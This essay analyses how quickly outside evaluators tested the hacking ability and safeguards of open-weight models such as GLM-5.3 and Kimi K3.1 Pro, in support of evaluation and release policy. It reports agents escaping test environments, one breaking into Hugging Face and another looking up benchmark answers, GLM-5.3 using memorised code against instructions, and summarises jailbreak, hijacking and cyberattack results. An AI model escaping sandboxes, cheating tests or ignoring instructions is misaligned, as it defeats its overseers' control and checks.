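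In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits an earlier view on these risks after "Black October", a wave of newly disclosed critical software flaws and reported hacks. Lambert largely stands by that view but is nervous about it. It would be hasty to blame the wave on open weights, because defenders also look for flaws, often with the same models, and may have found and fixed some of the disclosed flaws before anyone attacked them.

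## Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, without and with a delay

GLM-5.3, the model behind Lambert's argument, is also useful for studying what delaying the release of weights achieves, because Z.ai had released a closely related model two months earlier with almost no delay. Z.ai made GLM-5.2 available to subscribers on 13 June 2026 and published its weights on 16 June. The company then trained the same base model further, launched the result as GLM-5.3 on 14 August and withheld the weights for two weeks.

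Comparing GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 doesn't isolate the effect of the delay. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 because it was better at hacking, and such a model also attracts more testers and attackers.

### Outside tests of GLM-5.2

Z.ai published no results on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, its refusals or its resistance to agent hijacking, so outsiders had to test for these. On 25 June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) covered tests by Semgrep and Graphistry, so the upper limit on the two firms' evaluation lag falls from 13 days to 9. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading American models at finding vulnerabilities and investigating security incidents, and cost roughly half as much to run.

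GLM-5.2 did less well when CAISI tested whether it could build attacks. On ExploitBench, the test based on Chrome flaws, it scored 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It also solved 39% of a set of difficult hacking challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5 and the 32% CAISI had estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI similarly estimated a lag of four to seven months. The two firms' results don't necessarily contradict CAISI's, since finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills.

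Whether GLM-5.2 refused depended heavily on how CAISI asked. The model refused most of the 30 requests that CAISI wrote with an openly malicious purpose, even with the most effective public jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI ran it as an agent on 10 of the ExploitBench tasks, with up to 300 turns for each. These tasks involve building real attacks but don't mention a malicious purpose, so an attacker could apparently get help just by leaving the purpose out.

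This makes the attack lag less informative for GLM-5.2. Someone who wanted help with an exploit could have started without a jailbreak or a stripped copy on the day the weights were released, or three days earlier with a subscription.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

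GLM-5.2's strong point was resisting agent hijacking. For each model, CAISI chose the most effective of 31 public attacks and planted it in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also ran a program that kept generating new attacks, and GLM-5.2 withstood more of them than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task, but the result is still reassuring for companies that build assistants on the model.

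CAISI warned that people who host the model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are.

SaferAI's evaluation reached the press later. The Next Web reported on it in August, at least 46 days after the weights release.

### What further training added

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of general text. The card includes Z.ai's own scores for both models. Baptista and Chen of Reuters give Z.ai's figures for Mythos 5, a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that lacks the cybersecurity safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations.

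| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws and confirming them) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attacks completed out of 869, with six hours for each) | 39 | 130 | 247 |

Z.ai's figures seem credible. Its ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2 is only three points above CAISI's, although the two used somewhat different set-ups.

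Z.ai's reason for the hold was that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", according to the model card. The company can only have been partly surprised, since it had deliberately let the model practise cyber tasks, as Axios reported. A plausible explanation in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, is that Z.ai meant to improve the model's ability to find flaws, and its ability to exploit them grew even faster as a side effect.

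That side effect is awkward for a company that presented the model as a tool for defence. GLM-5.3 was only modestly better than its predecessor at finding flaws, but it completed more than three times as many attacks on ExploitGym. Defenders sometimes build attacks to prove that a flaw is real, but attackers need them much more.

### Who could use GLM-5.3 during the hold

Press accounts give different impressions of how restricted the model was at launch. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes a limited release to trusted partners. But *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* (杨, 2026), a launch-day article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that Z.ai offered the model immediately to everyone on its coding plan, including new subscribers, with API access to follow soon. Subscriptions started at $18 a month.

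Reuters' account helps reconcile the two. Z.ai reserved the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users and apparently let ordinary subscribers use the rest. The hold therefore kept the public from downloading the weights but not from using the model through a subscription. Attackers could also subscribe, though Z.ai could monitor them.

Z.ai spent the two weeks evaluating the model's safety with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The partners' identities are less clear. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) names researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security companies, including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. But the article appeared two or three days after the launch and already reports their results, so they must have done much of the work before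 the hold began, though some may have continued afterwards. Either way, they worked with Z.ai, which announced the findings itself, so this was not independent evaluation in the sense used here.

### What Z.ai changed

According to DoNews, Z.ai wanted to limit the model's potential for attack while keeping its value for defence. At launch, the company said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The download includes the trained refusals but not the screening and monitoring systems.

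Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights on 28 August, 14 days after the model's launch (IT之家, *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*, 2026). Li Zixuan of Z.ai said the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's cyber abilities. The model card gives capability scores but no results from that evaluation.

The card's scores for CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym are identical to the ones Z.ai announced on 14 August, so either Z.ai did not repeat the tests on the hardened model, or the hardening did not reduce the model's ability to attack.

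One visible change was the licence. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) explains that the new licence is similar but requires some companies that sell access to the model to pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. The requirement applies to companies that, together with their affiliates, have more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months. It could stop a very large cloud provider from offering GLM-5.3 carelessly, but it doesn't cover smaller hosts, and criminals are unlikely to obey a licence.

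### The flaws Z.ai reported

On launch day Z.ai also opened a website for disclosing software flaws. The company had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including the Linux kernel, browser engines, and widely used VMware and Apache software.

Accounts differ on how serious the flaws were. Axios reported that over 1,000 were "critical and high", while SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) gives 1,097 as "medium-to-high", which could include many of only medium severity. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, cites Z.ai's blog for an average age of 26.6 years, with the oldest flaw dating from 1981. That average is high for a list that includes Android, which is younger than that, so it may cover only some of the flaws.

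It is also unclear how much GLM-5.3 contributed to the discoveries. Axios attributes them to Z.ai's GLM models in general, and people from security companies took part. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, sensibly points out that the numbers describe a disclosure programme, not a model.

It is unclear how many of these flaws the software's maintainers had fixed by 28 August, though this is the most important number for judging the hold. Fixing all 2,436 during the hold would have taken 174 fixes a day, so many probably remained open unless Z.ai had reported them well before the launch. GLM-5.3 can presumably find the unfixed flaws again, so an attacker who downloaded the weights could use it to search the same projects for them.

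Anthropic took longer over the same problem. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. According to the paper, models of similar ability reached everyone else about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Maintainers could still have been fixing the flaws those defenders found when Z.ai's list arrived.

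### How people reacted

On 17 August Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, linked to the GLM-5.3 launch page and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The warning could still be right even though OpenAI sells closed models and its own record weakens the case for them. A few weeks earlier, agents that OpenAI was evaluating had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, whose staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate the incident.

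Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, was more positive. He told Reuters that, as far as he knew, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. He took this as evidence that risk management for open-weight models in China was becoming more sophisticated. He also compared Z.ai's plans for auditing open-source projects to Anthropic's restricted programme, but with openness as an advantage instead of a drawback.

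Z.ai argued that an open world needs "an open shield" as well as open attack surfaces. It admitted that it could not control how people modified or used the model once it published the weights.

DeepLearning.AI's article suggests that the threat may not justify the level of alarm, partly because Kimi K3 had done poorly at the most serious kind of attack in government tests. Kimi K3's result is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored 54% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests, compared with 32% for Kimi K3.

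KIberblick's better argument for calm is that most people lack the hardware to run the model. The full GLM-5.3 takes up 1,508 gigabytes, and even the most compressed version, which loses a good deal of quality, takes up 217. Anyone who can afford such a machine could also have paid $20 for access to a hosted model. But KIberblick concedes that no provider can block someone who runs the model privately, which is what mattered to the attacker in Taiwan.

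### Did the hold bring the evaluation closer?

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on 17 September, according to Fasano and colleagues. That was 20 days after Z.ai released the weights, compared with 31 days for GLM-5.2.

| | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted release | 13 June | 14 August |
| Weights release | 16 June | 28 August |
| Hold | 3 days | 14 days |
| CAISI's publication | 17 July | 17 September |
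| Days from weights release to publication | 31 | 20 |
| Days from hosted release to publication | 34 | 34 |

CAISI's evaluation came 34 days after the hosted release for both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The lag between open-weight release and evaluation was 11 days shorter for GLM-5.3 because Z.ai held back its weights 11 days longer.

If CAISI starts work when a model launches, each day that Z.ai delays the weights shortens the evaluation lag by a day. Z.ai would then have needed a delay of 34 days to release the weights together with the report. But the match may be a coincidence. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only after downloading the weights. If it did the same with GLM-5.3, it could not have started before 28 August, and it worked faster the second time for some other reason. For example, it already knew GLM-5.2, and it may have needed less time because it concentrated on hacking.

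The hold would help more reliably if the developer gave government evaluators access at the start. Even then, 14 days might be too short for a full assessment, because CAISI took 22 days after the weights release to finish its work on GLM-5.2.

If attackers could get help from both models on the day the weights came out, as CAISI's tests suggest for GLM-5.2, the attack lag is zero and the gap is 31 days for GLM-5.2 and 20 for GLM-5.3. The shorter gap is an improvement, but CAISI's report still came too late to influence the release.

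### Did the weights come out safer?

Later tests give little sign that they did. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported on 29 September that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting such models, so it benefits from this result.

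The security company Irregular found something similar a month later. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) covered its report on 29 October, 62 days after Z.ai released the weights. Irregular tested the official weights on 13 simulated attacks that required several dependent steps, such as breaking into one application and using it to reach other machines. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

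The lack of refusals does not prove that the safeguards failed. Z.ai said it had designed them to allow authorised security testing, and a simulated attack may look like authorised testing. But a real attacker can present an attack in the same way. GLM-5.2 had complied just as readily when CAISI tested it, so two weeks of extra work made no visible difference to refusals.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code that the model remembered from training had helped. In separate tests, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had explicitly forbidden this. Capability scores from tests that use familiar open-source code may therefore exaggerate how well the model would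 do on unfamiliar software. Irregular has also seen closed models use memorised code, so this doesn't necessarily favour GLM-5.3 in comparisons with them.

Other evaluators agree that GLM-5.3 is a large step up. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October, 63 days after the weights release. It found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models and puts it six to seven months behind the best closed ones.

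None of these tests can isolate the effect of the delay. Doing so would require running the same safeguard test on the version Z.ai launched on 14 August and on the weights it published on 28 August. KIberblick is right that outsiders can't judge what Z.ai achieved in between.

Even excellent hardening would probably have delayed capable attackers by weeks at most, since a version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed was on Hugging Face by early October. A hold can do more lasting good if maintainers use it to fix flaws, or if the developer is prepared to withhold the weights when tests go badly. Z.ai announced the two-week schedule in advance and kept to it. It might have extended the hold after an alarming result, but it did not say publicly what result would have led it to do so.

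On the available evidence, the delay probably did little to make the published weights safer. More clearly, it gave the public two weeks' warning and gave defenders some time to scan their code with Z.ai's new services. It also set a precedent, because a Chinese company publicly accepted that a model's hacking ability can be a reason to wait. That may make it easier to ask for a longer and better-documented delay next time.

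### GLM-5.3-Flash, released without a hold

By 27 August, while Z.ai was still holding back the main model, it had released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash and its weights, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). Flash has 320 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.3. It is released under the MIT licence, so even the largest hosts need no security review.

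A shorter delay for a weaker model is reasonable, and Flash may well be much worse at hacking, but its size alone doesn't show that. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have the same base model, and further training more than doubled the score on ExploitBench. More people could also run Flash privately, because at 4 bits per parameter it would take up about 160 gigabytes, less than the most heavily compressed version of GLM-5.3.

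Before releasing Flash, Z.ai let the public try it under the name "Ox Alpha" on OpenRouter and OpenCode, two services for using AI models. This gave evaluators little head start. They could have tested Ox Alpha, but they had little reason to prioritize it when they didn't know who had made it or whether anyone would ever be able to download it.

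## Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, tested before and after the weights

CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 both came out after the models' weights. In July 2026, between those two releases, CAISI and UK AISI published findings on Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, before its weights came out.

The gap was longer for an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot released it on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation 36 days later, on 12 December. CAISI tested the model in November, so at least 12 of those days passed after testing ended.

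The wait probably did little harm. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark, the same as DeepSeek V3.1, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. Not many people were using it either, and in its first month it had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face as R1 had in the same period. CAISI measured the model's abilities and its political censorship but published no results on jailbreaks.

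### Kimi K3, four days before the weights

Moonshot opened K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 27 July (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The hold was 11 days and the evaluation lag was −4 days. Unlike R1, V4 Pro, gpt-oss and both GLM models, K3 had a published evaluation before its weights were released.

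The institutes updated their assessment on 12 August, after the weights release, so some of it could be newer than 23 July. The main scores date from 23 July or earlier, since Shen (2026) reported them on 24 July in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

Those scores come from ExploitBench, the test based on Chrome flaws. *ExploitBench* (2026) describes a set of 41 flaws, all reported since 2024, in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly code from websites. Patches already exist for them, so a model has to turn a known flaw into a working attack rather than find a new one. V8 is a notoriously hard target, and Google offers $10,000 for each of these flaws to the first researcher who can exploit it fully.

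Most attempts fail partway, so ExploitBench divides the work into 16 stages and records how far the model gets. The early stages involve reaching the faulty code and crashing the program. The last is arbitrary code execution, which means running any code the attacker likes on the target.

K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the leading models did so on an average of 20. K3 could still score 32% because models get credit for the earlier stages of an attack. If every stage counted equally, 32% would be an average of about five out of 16 stages per flaw.

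K3 could still succeed occasionally, despite having no successes in 41 tries. Its true success rate on flaws like these is probably below 7%, since a 7% rate would produce 41 straight failures only about 5% of the time (0.93⁴¹ ≈ 0.05). K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain than its gap to the American models, though K3 was also ahead on the institutes' other test. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21% only six days earlier, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

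### The simulated company network

The other test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A model starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete 32 steps, ending with stealing data. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge.

K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. The later steps are harder, so K3's average overstates how close it came to finishing, though it did finish in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

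One success in ten attempts is a very imprecise measure of the true success rate, which could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who made 22 attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). In a real network, the earlier failures might alert someone. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately included a route to the goal.

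K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting either kind of task, even on Moonshot's own service, where the company could have added filters. Nobody needed a jailbreak or a copy with the safeguards removed to use it for hacking, so the attack lag was effectively zero. The gap is −4 − 0 = −4 days. The evaluators were ahead of people who needed the weights, but not of anyone willing to use Moonshot's service, who could have started on 16 July.

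### What the early assessment left out

UK AISI and CAISI called their assessment preliminary. They said they ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted, but did not give details. One possible reason is that evaluators are reluctant to send private test material to a developer's servers, where it might end up in training data.

As a result, K3's overall rating for hacking is based on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' ratings are based on more tasks, and more varied ones. The assessment also did not cover biology, chemistry, jailbreaks or agent hijacking, so someone deciding whether to build an assistant on K3 would have learned very little from it.

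On 10 August, 14 days after the weights release, Agarwal (2026) published *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, which covers jailbreaks, honesty, refusals and dangerous knowledge, among other things. Agarwal tested K3 both on Moonshot's service and on another company's servers using the published weights. Comparing the two could show which protections disappear when someone else runs the weights. But Moonshot's version had both a filter and step-by-step reasoning switched on, and the other had neither, so either could explain a difference in results.

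In August, K3 also escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The July assessment had not covered this kind of behavior, and the weights were already public.

### How Moonshot filtered K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 (24 October in Beijing). In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company describes the model as K3 with much more post-training and promises to release the weights by 4 November. If it released them on that day, they came out 12 days after launch.

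Moonshot noticed that the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting flaws as this training grew. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the improvement partly to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between the first broad training on text and the later practice on tasks. The other source was security tasks in that later practice. Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, which seems generous given that the practice included security tasks.

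Moonshot removed the security data from both stages but kept the general coding tasks. It then measured the effect with an unpublished in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must achieve arbitrary code execution with the software's usual defences on. The K3.1 Pro versions had three attempts at each task.

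| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the data removal | 90.5% |

Few developers publish a comparison like this between filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model. How effective the filter looks depends on the measure. It doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement from the extra training, which added 47.7 points to K3's score with the filter and would have added 57.2 without it.

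However, percentages understate differences near 100%, as with CAISI's easy benchmarks. K3 solved 0.5 tasks for every one it failed, the released K3.1 Pro solved 4.3, and the unfiltered version solved 9.5. On the logarithmic scale that CAISI uses for ability, the filter cancelled ln(9.5 / 4.3) / ln(9.5 / 0.5) ≈ 27% of the improvement. The filter looks more effective on this scale, but most of the improvement remains by either measure.

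This fits Casper and colleagues' conclusion that filtering seems to work best when developers leave a whole field out of the training data. Moonshot could hardly leave out programming, because it was selling a coding model, and writing an exploit consists largely of understanding and writing code. Moonshot also started from K3, so anything K3 had already learned about security stayed in the model.

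### Moonshot's rule for releasing weights

Moonshot's reason for the filter was that it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Maier reports that the company said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot also argued that open models help organisations check their own software, especially old systems that get little attention.

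The filter mattered under this kind of rule, at least on Moonshot's own test. It moved K3.1 Pro from almost 5 points ahead of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash to almost 5 points behind, so Moonshot could publish the weights without setting a new record for open models.

But Moonshot's rule is looser than the one OpenAI used for gpt-oss, which included a comparison with other open-weight models. Moonshot's "absolute frontier" includes closed models, which have protections that downloaded open models lack, so an open release can add to the danger even if it is well behind the frontier. The rule also permits more dangerous open models as closed models improve.

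In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines, another developer of open-weight models, treats a finding that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capability as important but not sufficient.

### Safeguards that held only against direct requests

FAR.AI published the first of two outside tests of K3.1 Pro on 9 November, 17 days after the launch and 5 days after the release of the weights. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) asked the model for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It complied with 0.3% of direct requests, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests when they used a simple jailbreak.

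The 99.4% is a maximum, so some combinations of request and attack scored lower. Still, the jailbreak worked in every field tested and didn't need to be adapted to each request. V4 Pro had shown almost the same pattern in May. Moonshot removed only security data, so the filter was never meant to prevent this in biology or chemistry.

FAR.AI's publication also reports the first dated jailbreak, so the attack lag is at most 5 days. The lag is 7 days for the stripped copy, which its maker advertised by 11 November.

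### Level with Mythos 5 on network attacks

The government results took longer. On 8 December, 46 days after the launch and 34 days after the weights, UK AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). AISI had built three new simulated networks with stronger security than The Last Ones, and K3.1 Pro did about as well on them as Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model from June. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the detailed results.

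| Network | K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life (starts inside the network) | 3 of 10 attempts completed | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced (starts outside, without passwords) | 1 of 10 | None, but reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy (no known way in) | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Doing Life simulates a small company that follows basic security advice and runs antivirus software on every machine. K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both worked around the antivirus software. K3.1 Pro's one extra completion in ten attempts is no evidence that it is better than Mythos 5, and UK AISI acknowledges that so few attempts could hide modest differences in either direction.

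UK AISI planted no route through the Zero Energy simulation, and a security review had found none. K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 failed every time, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. This suggests that an organisation with a well-secured network and no known weaknesses was fairly safe from K3.1 Pro acting alone. Small companies with ordinary defences had more reason to worry, although nobody was watching for an attack in these simulations or the earlier one.

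Each successful run cost about $42 in API fees. Attackers would also have to pay for failed runs. If those cost about the same, one completed attack would cost an average of about $140 on Doing Life ($42 / 0.3) and $420 on the advanced version ($42 / 0.1). Both are much less than 20 hours of an expert's time would cost.

K3.1 Pro refused none of these tasks, even though UK AISI used no jailbreak and ran it through the API as Moonshot offered it. UK AISI had switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the comparison. FAR.AI's test asked openly for help with attacks, which GLM-5.2 had also mostly refused. This may explain why the 0.3% in that test looks inconsistent with UK AISI's result.

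In July, UK AISI had avoided predicting whether open-weight models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that closed models had made that spring. K3.1 Pro matched them about four and a half months after Mythos 5. Open models lagged closed ones by roughly as long as before, but the skills they gained were far more serious.

UK AISI's networks test whether a model can carry a long attack through to the end, while Moonshot's test measured exploit writing, which UK AISI did not examine this time. UK AISI's result therefore doesn't refute Moonshot's figures for the filter. It does cast some doubt on Moonshot's claim to be behind closed models at least three months old, because K3.1 Pro performed as well as one of them. At a minimum, removing exploit data did not stop the model from being good at breaking into networks.

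### The Kimi lags side by side

| Model | Evaluation | Days from hosted release | Days from weights release |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking | CAISI, capability | 36 | 36 |
| K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, hacking | 7 | −4 |
| K3 | Agarwal, broad safety audit | 25 | 14 |
| K3.1 Pro | FAR.AI, safeguards | 17 | 5 |
| K3.1 Pro | UK AISI, hacking | 46 | 34 |

For K3.1 Pro, the gap to UK AISI's evaluation is 29 days if the attack lag is 5 days. If the lag is counted as zero, because hacking needed no jailbreak, the gap is 34 days.

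Government evaluators reported sooner on K3, the less dangerous model. They published a warning about it before its weights came out, though it could not complete any attack on ExploitBench. K3.1 Pro matched one of the summer's best hacking models, and the public had no government results on it for over a month after its weights were released. Yet Moonshot had held back K3.1 Pro's weights a day longer than K3's, and UK AISI didn't need them because it tested the model through the API.

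The July assessment was most likely fast because it was small. It used two tests that UK AISI or CAISI had already run on other models, whereas the December evaluation used three new networks. At the December pace, Moonshot would have had to hold the weights for 46 days to publish them alongside the results. UK AISI could have released a quick result from The Last Ones during the hold and the fuller study later. The quick result would also have allowed a direct comparison with K3, which the new networks don't.

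### Did anyone change a release because of a test?

There is no public sign that the July assessment affected K3's release. Moonshot published the weights on its promised deadline, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that they came "as promised". Four days would have been enough to postpone the release but probably not to retrain the model.

Moonshot also had little reason to postpone the release. The assessment's main finding was that K3 was well behind the American models, which is reassuring under a rule that compares a model with the most capable ones, open or closed. Another reader could have found the same assessment concerning, because K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, and its safeguards had not hindered the hacking.

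K3.1 Pro is a better example of a test changing what a company released. Moonshot itself measured the model's growing hacking ability during development and removed training data because of it, though it still released the model. Public pressure may have contributed to that decision. China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week before the launch, but that was too late to have prompted the change, because Moonshot must have removed the data while training the model.

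Outside evaluators found in July that K3 helped with attacks without any resistance. Of their findings, this was the easiest for Moonshot to act on, but three months later K3.1 Pro did the same. Moonshot may have accepted this deliberately, since refusals would also hinder people testing their own networks, but the evaluation had no visible effect on the next model's safeguards either.

### Could someone train the skills back?

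To restore a skill that filtering has removed, someone would have to teach it to the model. No one has published a test of this on K3.1 Pro, so the evidence has to come from other models.

That evidence is mixed. Wallace and colleagues made only modest gains when they trained gpt-oss to hack, whereas Z.ai's further training made GLM-5.3 far better at writing exploits than GLM-5.2. But Z.ai had the staff and computing power of a leading laboratory, which few attackers have.

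The material for retraining K3.1 Pro would not be hard to find, because software flaws become public all the time and a computer can check whether an exploit works. Retraining would be expensive because the model is so large. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes and K3.1 Pro is in the same size class, so the work would need a large cluster of chips and people who know how to use one, which a government could manage.

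But an attacker would gain little by putting the data back. Moonshot's unfiltered version gives a rough idea of the effect, and it solved only 9.5 points more than the released version. An attacker can already use the released version, which solved 81%, to write exploits and try again when it fails. Whether filtered skills can be trained back would matter much more if filtering had lowered the score to K3's 33%.

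Moonshot could find out more easily than anyone else because it has the filtered model, the unfiltered one and the data it removed. It could retrain the filtered model on that data and report how much computing it took to close the 9.5-point gap. If it took a few hours, the filter would provide little protection. If it took months, other developers would have a good reason to filter more thoroughly.

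## The releases compared

Evaluation lags vary as widely across developers as they do among Moonshot's models. Eight releases have dates firm enough to compare. All figures in the table except the two release dates are in days, and lags are measured from the weights release.

| Model | Hosted release | Weights release | First jailbreak | First stripped copy | First capability evaluation | First safeguard evaluation | Gap (capability) | Gap (safeguards) |
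|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 20 Jan 2025 | 7 | 14 | 44 | 11 | 37 | 4 |
| gpt-oss | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2025 | 7 | | 56 | 66 | 49 | 59 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 Nov 2025 | 6 Nov 2025 | | | 36 | | | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 Apr 2026 | 24 Apr 2026 | 17 | | 4 | 17 | −13 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 13 Jun 2026 | 16 Jun 2026 | 9 | | 9 | 31 | 0 | 22 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | 27 Jul 2026 | | | −4 | 14 | | |
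| GLM-5.3 | 14 Aug 2026 | 28 Aug 2026 | 32 | 33 | 20 | 32 | −12 | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 Oct 2026 | 4 Nov 2026 | 5 | 7 | 34 | 5 | 29 | 0 |

Each "first" is the earliest known case, so the gaps could be wrong in either direction. The capability column counts tests that include hacking or other dangerous tasks. The safeguard column leaves out KELA's report on R1, which gives examples instead of success rates. R1's stripped copy is the distilled version that FAR.AI retrained.

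Each gap in the table starts at the first known attack. But attackers could probably get help from most of the 2026 models on the day the weights came out. If so, the gap for those models equals the evaluation lag.

The jailbreak date for GLM-5.2 has the weakest evidence. On 25 June, Axios cited Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, as saying that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak for hacking. The same article covered the first outside capability tests, so the capability gap of zero means only that the jailbreak and the tests had both happened by that date.

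### Are governments getting faster?

CAISI produced the government evaluations of six of these models, UK AISI produced the one for K3.1 Pro, and the two evaluated K3 together.

| Model | Days from hosted release | Days from weights release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 253 | 253 |
| gpt-oss | 56 | 56 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 36 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 34 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | −4 |
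| GLM-5.3 | 34 | 20 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 34 |

The lag from weights release to independent safety evaluation fell from 253 days for R1 to 7 days for V4 Pro, and K3's evaluation came out before its weights. But the improvement wasn't steady. K3.1 Pro's lag was about the same as K2 Thinking's a year earlier.

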